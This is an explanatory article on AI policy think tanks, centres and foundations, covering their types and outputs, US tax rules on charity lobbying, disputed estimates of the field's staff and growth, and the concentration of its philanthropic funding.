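# AI think tanks, centres and foundations: their growth, their shared funding and staff, and how their work is judged

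## What these organisations are and what they produce

AI think tanks, centres and foundations are organisations that study how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence, or that pay others to study it. Their subjects include job losses, surveillance, the military's slow adoption of AI, and the risk that a very capable system escapes human control. Some favour more regulation and some oppose it. GovAI (2026), which began in 2016, describes itself as one of the first AI policy think tanks. Many of the others have appeared since 2020.

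None of these organisations can pass a law, license a product or order a company to run a test. They can only bring about change by influencing people who can, such as legislators, officials and executives. This makes the value of their work hard to establish. An organisation can publish a great deal and keep its donors happy without anyone being able to say what would be different if it had never existed.

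### The types of organisation

A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces research and advice meant to affect policy. One example, GovAI, started at Yale University and is now an independent charity. In November 2026 it announced a permanent office in Washington, where it hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has no separate charitable status. IAPS explains that an older think tank, Rethink Priorities, sponsors it and handles its operations, and that IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS takes no money from for-profit companies.

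The Foundation for American Innovation is also a think tank, despite its name. It started an AI policy programme in April 2023. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026) reports that the foundation has now renamed the programme "Super Intelligence Policy".

A centre is a research unit on AI policy or safety, usually inside a university. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service and writes for decision-makers about the security implications of new technologies. Organisations can move between types, as GovAI has.

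A foundation, in the strict sense, gives grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. As Open Philanthropy, it recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS, for staff salaries and other running costs. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, described the wider portfolio in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). "Longtermist" refers to the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal. The funder supported research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, and advocacy for the few goals it already considered clearly good. It also paid for scholarships, career advice and training.

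Advocacy groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation in Washington, campaign for particular laws. They overlap with think tanks, since advocates publish research and researchers lobby a little. Super PACs exist to win elections, so a count of research organisations should leave them out. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as they do not give to candidates directly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described one that started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and that aimed to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 rival committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money too.

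Fellowship programmes pay or train people to work in policy. GovAI ran a full-time, three-month fellowship in Washington for 13 people in autumn 2025 and for 17 in summer 2026. It also teaches a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

Companies also support policy work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a standing industry body. OpenAI also gives grants, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced funding for 14 projects led by independent organisations. The projects are meant to test, challenge and build on ideas from a policy paper OpenAI published in April, so the company chose the starting point even where it invited disagreement.

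*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a report for IAPS, examined the British, American and Japanese government institutes. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central work was testing models, for example to see whether one could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Some counts of the field include these institutes because they do safety research and hire the same kind of researcher as think tanks. But taxpayers fund them and governments set their mandates. They are also among the readers think tanks are trying to reach, so a total that includes them mixes organisations that give advice with organisations that receive it. Including even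 one can also distort a total of the field's budgets, since Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030.

### The kinds of output

| Output | What it is | Main readers or users |
|---|---|---|
| Long report | Tens of pages with a summary at the front | Specialists, and officials working on that subject |
| Policy brief | A few pages on one question | Legislators' staff and busy officials |
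| Model legislation | Draft text for a law | Legislators and the lawyers who draft for them |
| Consultation response | Comments on an agency's plan or draft standard | The agency that asked |
| Testimony | A statement to a hearing, often with questions | Committee members and the press |
| Court brief | Argument from an organisation that is not a party to the case | Judges |
| Private briefing | A meeting or an unpublished memo | One office, sometimes one person |
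| Trained staff | Graduates of fellowships and courses | The offices that hire them |

Araujo and colleagues' report is a fairly typical long report, at about forty pages before the references. Its stated aim is to improve discussion of a new kind of institution rather than to advocate for one. GovAI was sending comments to federal agencies by 2022. The AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief* page lists testimony by institute staff before a House subcommittee on workforce protections, in June 2026, and before a committee of the Philadelphia City Council. The Foundation for American Innovation filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

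Private briefings are harder to see than published work. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS described two lines of work: deep research on its own agenda, and quick outputs or briefings for decision-makers with an immediate need. It said that some of its work is not public, so outsiders can judge it only by what it publishes.

### What 501(c)(3) status allows

Most American research charities have 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return they accept limits on political activity. The main ones, set out in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress (Chung, 2025), are that they may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may take no part in election campaigns. Social welfare groups under section 501(c)(4) and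 trade associations under 501(c)(6) may lobby without limit, and may also campaign if that is not their main activity.

"Lobbying" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation for charities that opt into fixed spending limits, gives the most exact definition. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Communication with other officials also counts if they may help to formulate the legislation and the main purpose is to influence it. Grass-roots lobbying is a communication to the public that meets the same two conditions and also encourages people to act.

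The IRS, the federal tax authority, also says that legislation does not include the decisions of executive agencies. In one of the regulation's examples, an organisation sends an agency a complete set of detailed rules for licensing day care providers, a week after the state passed a law requiring such rules. This does not count as lobbying, so an AI charity can likewise send a regulator proposed testing rules.

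Even on a live bill, a charity may take sides. The regulation exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", and nonpartisan does not mean neutral. A study may argue for a position if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusion. The examples are about pesticides:

- A report sets out the costs and benefits of using pesticides, of controlling them and of developing alternatives, and concludes that prompt legislation is necessary. The exemption covers it.
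- A fact sheet argues for pending bills to curtail pesticides, cites the experiments that support its case and omits the ones that do not. The exemption does not cover it.
- A balanced study supports a Senate bill and names the undecided senators on the committee. The exemption still applies. If the study ends by telling readers to write to those senators, it no longer does.

The IRS also uses what the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* calls the "methodology test" to decide whether advocacy counts as educational. The test is based on how an organisation argues, chiefly whether it gives a factual basis for its view.

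Whether a document counts as lobbying also depends on how it reaches a legislature. In the regulation's example, unsolicited written testimony against a bill is direct lobbying. According to Chung, testimony that a legislature officially requests generally is not, and neither is technical advice that a committee requests in writing. Model legislation needs care, because a proposal that the organisation supports counts as "specific legislation" even before anyone introduces it. If a charity writes a report mainly for a campaign and then mails it out with an appeal to contact legislators, the report's costs from the preceding six months can retroactively become lobbying costs.

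The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the lobbying limits for charities that opt in to them. These charities may spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million a year. A think tank that spends $5 million a year may spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, or 8%. One that spends $50 million is limited to $1 million, or 2%. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to appeals to the public. An organisation that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and heavy overspending over four years can lose it its tax-exempt status.

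Few eligible charities opt in, however. Chung cites an estimate of under 2%, and private foundations may not opt in at all. Organisations that don't opt in work under an older rule that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of their activities, with no fixed threshold. Under that rule, urging the public in an article to support a general policy can be lobbying even if the article mentions no bill.

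That uncertainty may make some lawyers nervous and some reports bland. Still, the tax code does not stop an organisation from saying which agency should act. Its recommendations to an agency can be as specific as it likes, and it can recommend a named bill if it presents the opposing arguments fairly.

The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes the campaign rule as an absolute ban on supporting or opposing candidates. A lower court recently left the ban in place, and The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates* (2026) reported that the Justice Department wants an appeals court to reverse that decision.

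### From funding to outcome

The work of all these bodies fits a simple chain:

funding → output → use by a decision-maker → outcome

An output is something an organisation produces, such as a report, and an outcome is what someone does differently because of it. It is easy to document that Open Philanthropy paid for salaries at IAPS and that IAPS researchers wrote, among other things, the report on government safety institutes. The report led to an outcome only if an official designing such an institute drew on it and the institute turned out differently as a result.

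Counting reports measures the second link. The count can overstate influence if nobody reads the reports. It can also understate influence because it leaves out well-timed private briefings and the work of former fellows who now draft bills in Senate offices.

Evidence of use is better, but it doesn't show what would have happened anyway. Suppose an agency has already decided to require incident reports from AI companies when a think tank submits a comment recommending the same thing. The agency quotes the comment in its final rule, so the use is documented, but the comment changed nothing. Its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is zero. The impact would also be close to zero if another organisation had been about to make the same point.

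Advice can influence policy and still be bad. If one group persuades a legislature to pass a law and another later persuades it to repeal that law, both have had influence, but they cannot both have been right. Funders also struggle to tell whether the influence they pay for does good. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that his team often could not tell which intermediate goals (steps on the way to a good long-run result) were worth their cost, "or even net-positive". After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he found very little agreement on these goals, or on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A funder in that position could have traced every grant to a changed decision and still not have known whether the changes did good. He was writing before ChatGPT, and opinion may have become more settled since.

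### Actionable and generic advice

Critics of policy reports often complain that the advice is too vague to use. Two terms make the complaint more precise. A recommendation is actionable if it is specific enough for a named decision-maker to carry out: who does what, under what authority, when and at what cost. It is generic if it would fit almost any case and bind no one in particular. Here is an invented pair on the same subject:

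A generic recommendation might read, "Governments should work with stakeholders to ensure that hospitals use AI safely." An actionable one might read, "From 1 January, the health ministry should require hospitals to report within 72 hours any patient injury involving a diagnostic AI system, using its existing power to license hospital software. The ministry will need four more staff, at about £300,000 a year."

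A quick way to spot sentences of the first type is to replace "AI" with "lasers" or "agency nurses" and see that nothing is lost. The second sentence may be a poor idea, because seventy-two hours may be too short or the ministry may lack the power. But it is specific enough for a critic to find those faults, and for anyone to check a year later whether the ministry did it.

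## Counts of organisations and staff

There is no official register of AI think tanks, centres and foundations or their staff. The fullest public counts are by Stephen McAleese, who surveyed the AI safety field in 2022 and again in September 2025. He posted both surveys on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in the field write. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety, meaning how to build and test AI systems so that they stay under control. Another 100 did non-technical work such as policy research. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. These figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one.

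The non-technical figure matters more here because it covers the think tanks, policy centres and advocacy groups. McAleese originally counted 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. After publication he revised the text to 49 organisations with 500 FTEs, but the table beneath it still lists the original 45. The headline numbers here come from the revised text, and any sums over individual organisations come from the table.

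### How McAleese made his estimates

McAleese found organisations by searching Google and using Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles the results. He then checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and guessed how many of its people worked on AI safety. In the table, 29 of the 45 estimates are multiples of five, which suggests that many are rounded.

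The largest entry in the non-technical table is the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable AI models, with 50 people. The British government's institute has 25 and the American one 10, and the policy teams at OpenAI and DeepMind have 20 between them. Excluding these five government and company entries leaves 384 of the 489 FTEs, which is a better starting figure for think tanks.

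People who work at the listed organisations have disputed their entries. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which had 25 FTEs in the table, pointed out that the centre also covers ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. He expected similar overcounts at other broad bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its staff at about 18 FTEs, not the 10 in the technical table. The errors run in both directions and are large relative to the entries.

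### Why the growth rates disagree

Growth from 100 to 500 people between 2022 and 2025 is about 71% a year, but McAleese reports that the non-technical field grew by about 30% a year, in both organisations and staff. At that rate, 100 people would have become about 220. The technical figures are much closer together, since a doubling in three years is 26% a year and the fitted rate is 21%.

Much of the discrepancy comes from how McAleese estimated past headcounts. He had only current figures, so to extend his graph back to 2010 he gave each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding. He confirmed this when a reader told him that his total for 2015 looked too high. This method gives DeepMind ten people working on AI governance in 2010, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) 40 people from 2018 onwards. In 2018 GovAI was one team inside Oxford's Future of Humanity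 Institute, which had around 40 staff in total at its peak, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*.

This method overstates past staff numbers and understates growth. The organisations that the table dates to 2022 or earlier have a total of 294 FTEs, so the graph must show about 294 people for 2022, nearly three times as many as McAleese counted at the time. Growth from 294 to 489 is only 18.5% a year, and all of it comes from entries dated after 2022, because the method doesn't count later hiring by older organisations as growth.

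McAleese doesn't explain how he got the 30% figure from the non-technical data. He fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises and no single rate describes it. Growing from DeepMind's ten people in 2010 to 489 in 2025 takes compound growth of 29.6% a year, which rounds to his figure. If he used that calculation, the 30% is a fifteen-year average that starts from a team whose size in 2010 he never measured, and it is a poor guide to growth since 2022.

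The 71% figure is also flawed because McAleese counted different things in the two years. In 2022 he set out to count researchers who worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Readers urged him to apply this definition strictly, and one argued that his non-technical total should fall from 93 to about 55. McAleese cut several entries but kept 100 as his round figure. In 2025 he counted any organisation he thought contributed significantly to safety research, governance or advocacy, including a whistleblower support group and a watchdog.

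Six organisations have an estimate in both censuses, which makes a closer comparison possible. The 2022 figures are McAleese's middle estimates after his corrections.

| Organisation | FTEs, 2022 | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | 20 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
| Epoch AI (research on AI trends) | 4 | 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 10 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
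| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 93 |

The total rises by 46% a year. But a third of the increase is at the Leverhulme Centre, whose safety staff probably did not grow sixfold. More likely, McAleese counted a few people there in 2022 and most of the centre in 2025. If only a quarter of the 25 people should be counted, as the centre's employee suggested, the six organisations grew from 30 people to about 74, or 35% a year. The sample is small and biased towards growth, because it excludes organisations that closed before 2025. Still, 35% is probably a better guide to hiring at established organisations than 30% or 71%, because it comes from two actual estimates of the same organisations.

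### Foundings and closures

A database that appeared in July 2026 records events instead of people. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, closures, papers and grants. It has 24 foundings in 2024, more than in any other year, and only 7 in 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean that the number of new organisations founded fell by about 70% in a year.

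The fall in the database from 24 foundings in 2024 to 7 in 2025 mainly reflects when McAleese stopped collecting data. The database's compiler took new organisations from McAleese's 2025 census, whose two tables contain 26 entries with a founding year of 2024 and exactly 7 with a founding year of 2025. McAleese was working in September 2025, so he could not include groups founded in the last months of that year, and a group that is a few weeks old may not have a website for a search tool to find. The database also gives 31 foundings for the whole period from 2024 to mid-2026. The figures for 2024 and 2025 already add up to 31, so this leaves none for the first half of 2026, which is hardly credible.

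The record for 2024 also needs some caution. The compiler warned that he had searched recent years in far more detail than earlier ones, for which he often relied on retrospective accounts. He could easily have missed a two-person group that started in 2016 and closed in 2018. Of McAleese's 26 entries for 2024, 15 are technical organisations that don't work on policy, mostly small companies and university labs. The other 11 include the European AI Office and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has existed since 2000 and has a second row because it moved from research into advocacy. Without those two, there were nine new non-technical organisations in 2024.

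Closures are harder to count than foundings, because people announce a new organisation and often let an old one fade. Against its 31 foundings since 2024, the database has 8 closures or changes of direction. Over the whole period from 2005 it has just three closures:

- the FTX Future Fund, a grant programme that ended when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022
- the Future of Humanity Institute, in April 2024
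- OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group within the company that worked on controlling superhuman AI, in May 2024

The database omits at least three other closures. Arkose, a charity that encouraged experienced machine learning specialists to take up safety research, spoke individually to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding. AI Safety Support also closed, which a commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* blamed on lack of money. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in the United States, has shut down too. Adding these three doubles the number of closures, so the database's ratio of openings to closures is too high.

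An organisation can close even while its field is growing. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few others gave grants for AI safety. According to *Closing the LTFF*, it is now spending its remaining money, while other grantmakers run large programmes of their own and more are looking for ways to give away billions of dollars.

The history of the Future of Humanity Institute illustrates how poorly a count of openings and closings tracks the people involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It studied large questions about humanity's future, including risks from AI, well before most universities took them seriously. In the closing statement on its website, the institute blames its end on growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to that statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising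 and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Oxford called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers but gave no reason, in a statement that a reader quoted in the discussion of *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*.

By then much of the policy work had moved elsewhere. The Future of Humanity Institute's governance programme, now GovAI, became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. A database can record this departure as a founding, although the same people continued the same work. Other possible founding dates are earlier. GovAI dates itself to 2016, the institute dates the Oxford programme to 2017, and McAleese uses 2018.

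The dates in this timeline are therefore approximate for any organisation that grew out of another.

| Year | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | |
| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre; GovAI, by its own account | |
| 2017 | AI Now Institute; Long-Term Future Fund | |
| 2018 | Ada Lovelace Institute | |
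| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Centre for Long-Term Resilience | |
| 2021 | GovAI as an independent body; Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | |
| 2022 | Epoch AI; FTX Future Fund | FTX Future Fund |
| 2023 | British and American government institutes; the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI | |
| 2024 | European AI Office; AI Futures Project (AI forecasting) | Future of Humanity Institute; OpenAI's Superalignment team |
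| 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Arkose |

### Who counts as staff, and what counts as an organisation

In spring 2026 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety research, policy or training. The job included establishing each organisation's headcount and annual spending, and was to be done almost entirely from public information. MATS planned to publish the results in a formal report later in the year, but so far only the contractor's informal notes seem to be public. A separate MATS report on hiring summarises 23 interviews from late 2025 and contains no headcount.

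The notes give no totals, but they show two ways a staff count can go wrong. Some people appear on several organisations' staff pages, so adding up the pages would count them more than once. A contractor who spent weeks mapping the field for MATS found one man in a senior position at four organisations, and learned that he had funded many safety groups, which often led to a leadership or advisory role. A count can also miss contractors, and the one who mapped the field did not appear in any organisation's headcount.

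Some organisations are hard to count because they show almost no activity. The contractor found a great many websites with a statement of how important the problem is, a call to action and a contact address, but no sign of later activity. Someone told the contractor that one apparent example might be working quietly. Some policy groups do most of their work in private, so an outsider can't reliably tell whether an organisation with no visible activity is still operating.

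Many organisations work only partly on AI. Non-Trivial, which helps young people start research careers, puts perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort into AI risk and the rest into subjects such as climate and global health. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups, pays living stipends to some researchers and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, and not all of this concerns AI. A count can include such organisations in full, leave them out or include a guessed fraction. McAleese guessed fractions, and the Leverhulme Centre shows how wrong a guess can be. The contractor expected the problem to get worse as AI becomes a normal concern for organisations that work on many things.

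The sources disagree sharply about China's entry in the timeline, the China AI Safety and Development Association. McAleese gives it 10 FTEs. The MATS contractor, drawing on research by the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government, with no staff and almost no budget. Both descriptions could be fair, since people at the member institutions presumably do the association's work. If so, a census that also lists those institutions may count those people twice.

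### Who the counts leave out

McAleese counted people at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety. His critic from Berkeley objected that this is a poor proxy for the number of people working on it, because many academics do safety research without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese accepted the point, and had already said in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that he suspected the field was growing faster in universities than in new organisations.

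Conference papers support him, at least for technical work. A team that used an AI model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in the incomplete year of 2026. In 2019, 5 of the 9 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 that the team could check (16%) had one. But 26 of the 2,328 safety papers from all years were about policy and governance. Academics who study AI policy mostly publish elsewhere, so these conferences don't show how many of them McAleese missed.

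The same critic said that many Chinese groups were absent, including some that describe their work as AI safety. These groups are also hard to find by searching for organisations, because they tend to be inside universities. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

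Other readers named Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations as missing, none of which McAleese had come across. His table also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation. The MATS contractor, who had never heard of it before the mapping, found that it had 34 employees in 2026, which would make it the third largest entry, behind the European AI Office and GovAI. Missing one of the biggest advocacy organisations in Washington suggests that the method works best for groups the effective altruism community already knows.

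One reader estimated the shortfall from McAleese's own revisions. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years, apparently because he found more groups that had been active for some time with each new search. The reader calculated that if this continued, the 2025 total was too low by 50% to 100%. This is probably an overestimate, since some of the increase came from assigning organisations their current headcount in every past year.

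McAleese's list leaves out almost all groups that oppose AI regulation, because it is a census of AI safety. Part of those groups' growth is in election committees. Hashim and Irwin reported, for instance, that Leading the Future now has a sister committee that supports data centres. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, built up its AI programme in the same years as the groups on the list. McAleese's figures therefore describe the growth of one side of the debate plus some government offices, and can't show whether that side has outgrown its opponents.

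### How much growth there has been

The field has grown. Of the 45 non-technical organisations in McAleese's table, 19 started after 2022, and most of the errors described above concern the organisations' size, not whether they exist. The number of people listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, also rose, from 45 when McAleese counted them in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Anyone can add the label without changing jobs, so this is weak evidence about staffing, but it doesn't depend on a list of organisations.

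The rate is much less certain. If the older organisations had hired nobody since 2022, the new ones alone would have brought growth of about 18% a year. The 71% figure includes everyone McAleese added by widening his criteria, so it is almost certainly too high for the organisations he looked at. The six repeated estimates give a figure between the two, 35%, and growth at around that rate would double staff numbers roughly every two to three years. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research said that faster growth was limited by a shortage of senior people to supervise new recruits, even when there was money to pay the recruits, though most of the interviews were about technical work.

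Staff are also spread unevenly across the 19 new organisations. Of their 190 FTEs, 85 work for the three British, American and European government bodies. The other 16 organisations have 105, an average of between six and seven each, while GovAI alone has 40.

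## What grant records show about funding

Most of the organisations in these counts sell nothing, so they can employ only as many people as their donors pay for. Grant records are the best public evidence of who those donors are.

### Where the records come from

Some funders publish a database listing the recipient, amount and date of each grant. Coefficient Giving's is the most useful for this field. In mid-2026, someone compiling a digest of AI safety funders found 226 relevant grants in it for 2025, worth about $400 million. Coefficient Giving also makes grants it doesn't list, and the compiler could not find out their total value.

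American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It lists a charity's income, spending and assets, and the larger grants it makes to others. It usually doesn't show where the charity's money came from, because most charities, unlike private foundations, don't have to name their donors publicly.

A single year's return can also mislead. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control, declared $10 million of income in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it still spent $2.9 million. The return doesn't explain the fall, but accounting rules may. American charities often have to count a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so they can report little income the year after. Redwood is not short of money now. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and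 Biosecurity*, an update from September 2026, Coefficient Giving said its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

Researchers also name their funders in their papers' acknowledgements. The study that classified safety papers at three machine learning conferences searched these acknowledgements for funders. This method finds some funding that is missing from databases, but acknowledgements rarely give amounts, so small and large grants count equally.

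Some funding barely appears in any of these records. A donor can put money into a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity, take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The recipient's records may then name only that charity. A company that gives directly rather than through a foundation need not publish a list of its gifts. Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making its own grants, so some dollars appear in both organisations' totals.

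An organisation that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, which publishes most of them, is easier to investigate than one that depends on private gifts from investors. The best documented cases of dependence are therefore not necessarily the worst ones.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its AI funding seems to have grown faster than it planned. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this funding might not rise dramatically in 2026.

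Think tanks may receive little of this money. Coefficient Giving says the totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and other support for people entering the field. It doesn't list policy research separately. Technical safety received $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation that will do technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. That grant is nearly as large as the 2024 total. Epoch AI, whose data on AI trends many policy researchers use, is to receive $68 million over three years.

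Its best-known grant for policy research is much older. In 2019, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An often-quoted statistic from the database of events in AI safety is that grants for AI governance rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. However, the yearly figures its compiler quotes leave out 2019. If the whole CSET grant is counted in that year, governance funding was three times as high in 2019 as in 2023, so it did not rise steadily over the period.

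About four-fifths of the money that Coefficient Giving directs comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Tuna wrote for Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that they had always meant Coefficient Giving's research to serve other donors too. In 2025 other donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes, from malaria to farm animals.

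The next funders are far smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Most of its grants are meant to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Future of Life Institute both makes grants and campaigns, so its total spending is higher than the amount it gives to others.

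A different group of foundations pays for work on jobs, civil rights, education and the arts. The MacArthur Foundation and nine others, including Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI in 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. The foundations give most of this through their own grants in the agreed areas, and the rest through a pooled fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the pool, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Separately, the MacArthur Foundation gave AI Now $2 million as part of $10 million in grants to universities and think tanks. In September Humanity AI (2026) offered another $10 million for projects led by communities, such as workers, artists and teachers. The total commitment averages a substantial $100 million a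 year, but only part of it will pay for policy research.

European philanthropy works on a smaller scale. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to public interest groups in 27 countries, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. That is roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI alone is due to receive.

### Money from the AI boom

Much larger sums may come from people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a large stake in OpenAI, expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of models. Some of this counts towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The digest of funders estimates that about $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026. Other parts of the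 foundation's spending have little to do with policy. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder, which makes the pledge worth about $21 billion. After that estimate, the company's value rose from $183 billion to close to $1 trillion by September 2026. If the founders have kept most of their shares, the pledge is now worth around $100 billion on paper. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company has promised to match them.

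These pledges are not grants, and the founders have named no recipients. A think tank also cannot easily pay salaries with shares in a private company. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

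### Measuring concentration

Funder concentration is how far a field's money comes from a few sources. Economists measure the same thing in markets by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for a single funder. Four equal funders each have a share of 0.25, which squares to 0.0625, and the four squares add up to an index of 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is four in this example.

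The three philanthropic funders credited most often in the acknowledgements of safety papers were Open Philanthropy, with 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Their shares of these 138 credits are 0.87, 0.07 and 0.06. The index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.76, the same concentration as about 1.3 equal-sized funders.

This is weak evidence about think tanks, because hardly any of the papers were about policy and policy groups mostly publish reports on their own websites. A foundation could pay for half the AI policy staff in Washington without appearing in any conference paper. The calculation also leaves out governments, companies and every funder below the top three. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers in the sample.

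Dollar amounts are a better basis for the index. The digest of funders has estimates for these organisations' AI safety grants, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
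| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| **Concentration index** | **0.57** | **0.38** |
| **Equivalent number of equal funders** | **1.8** | **2.6** |

The table leaves out two small funds with incomplete figures. Including them, or using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million for 2025, would barely change the index.

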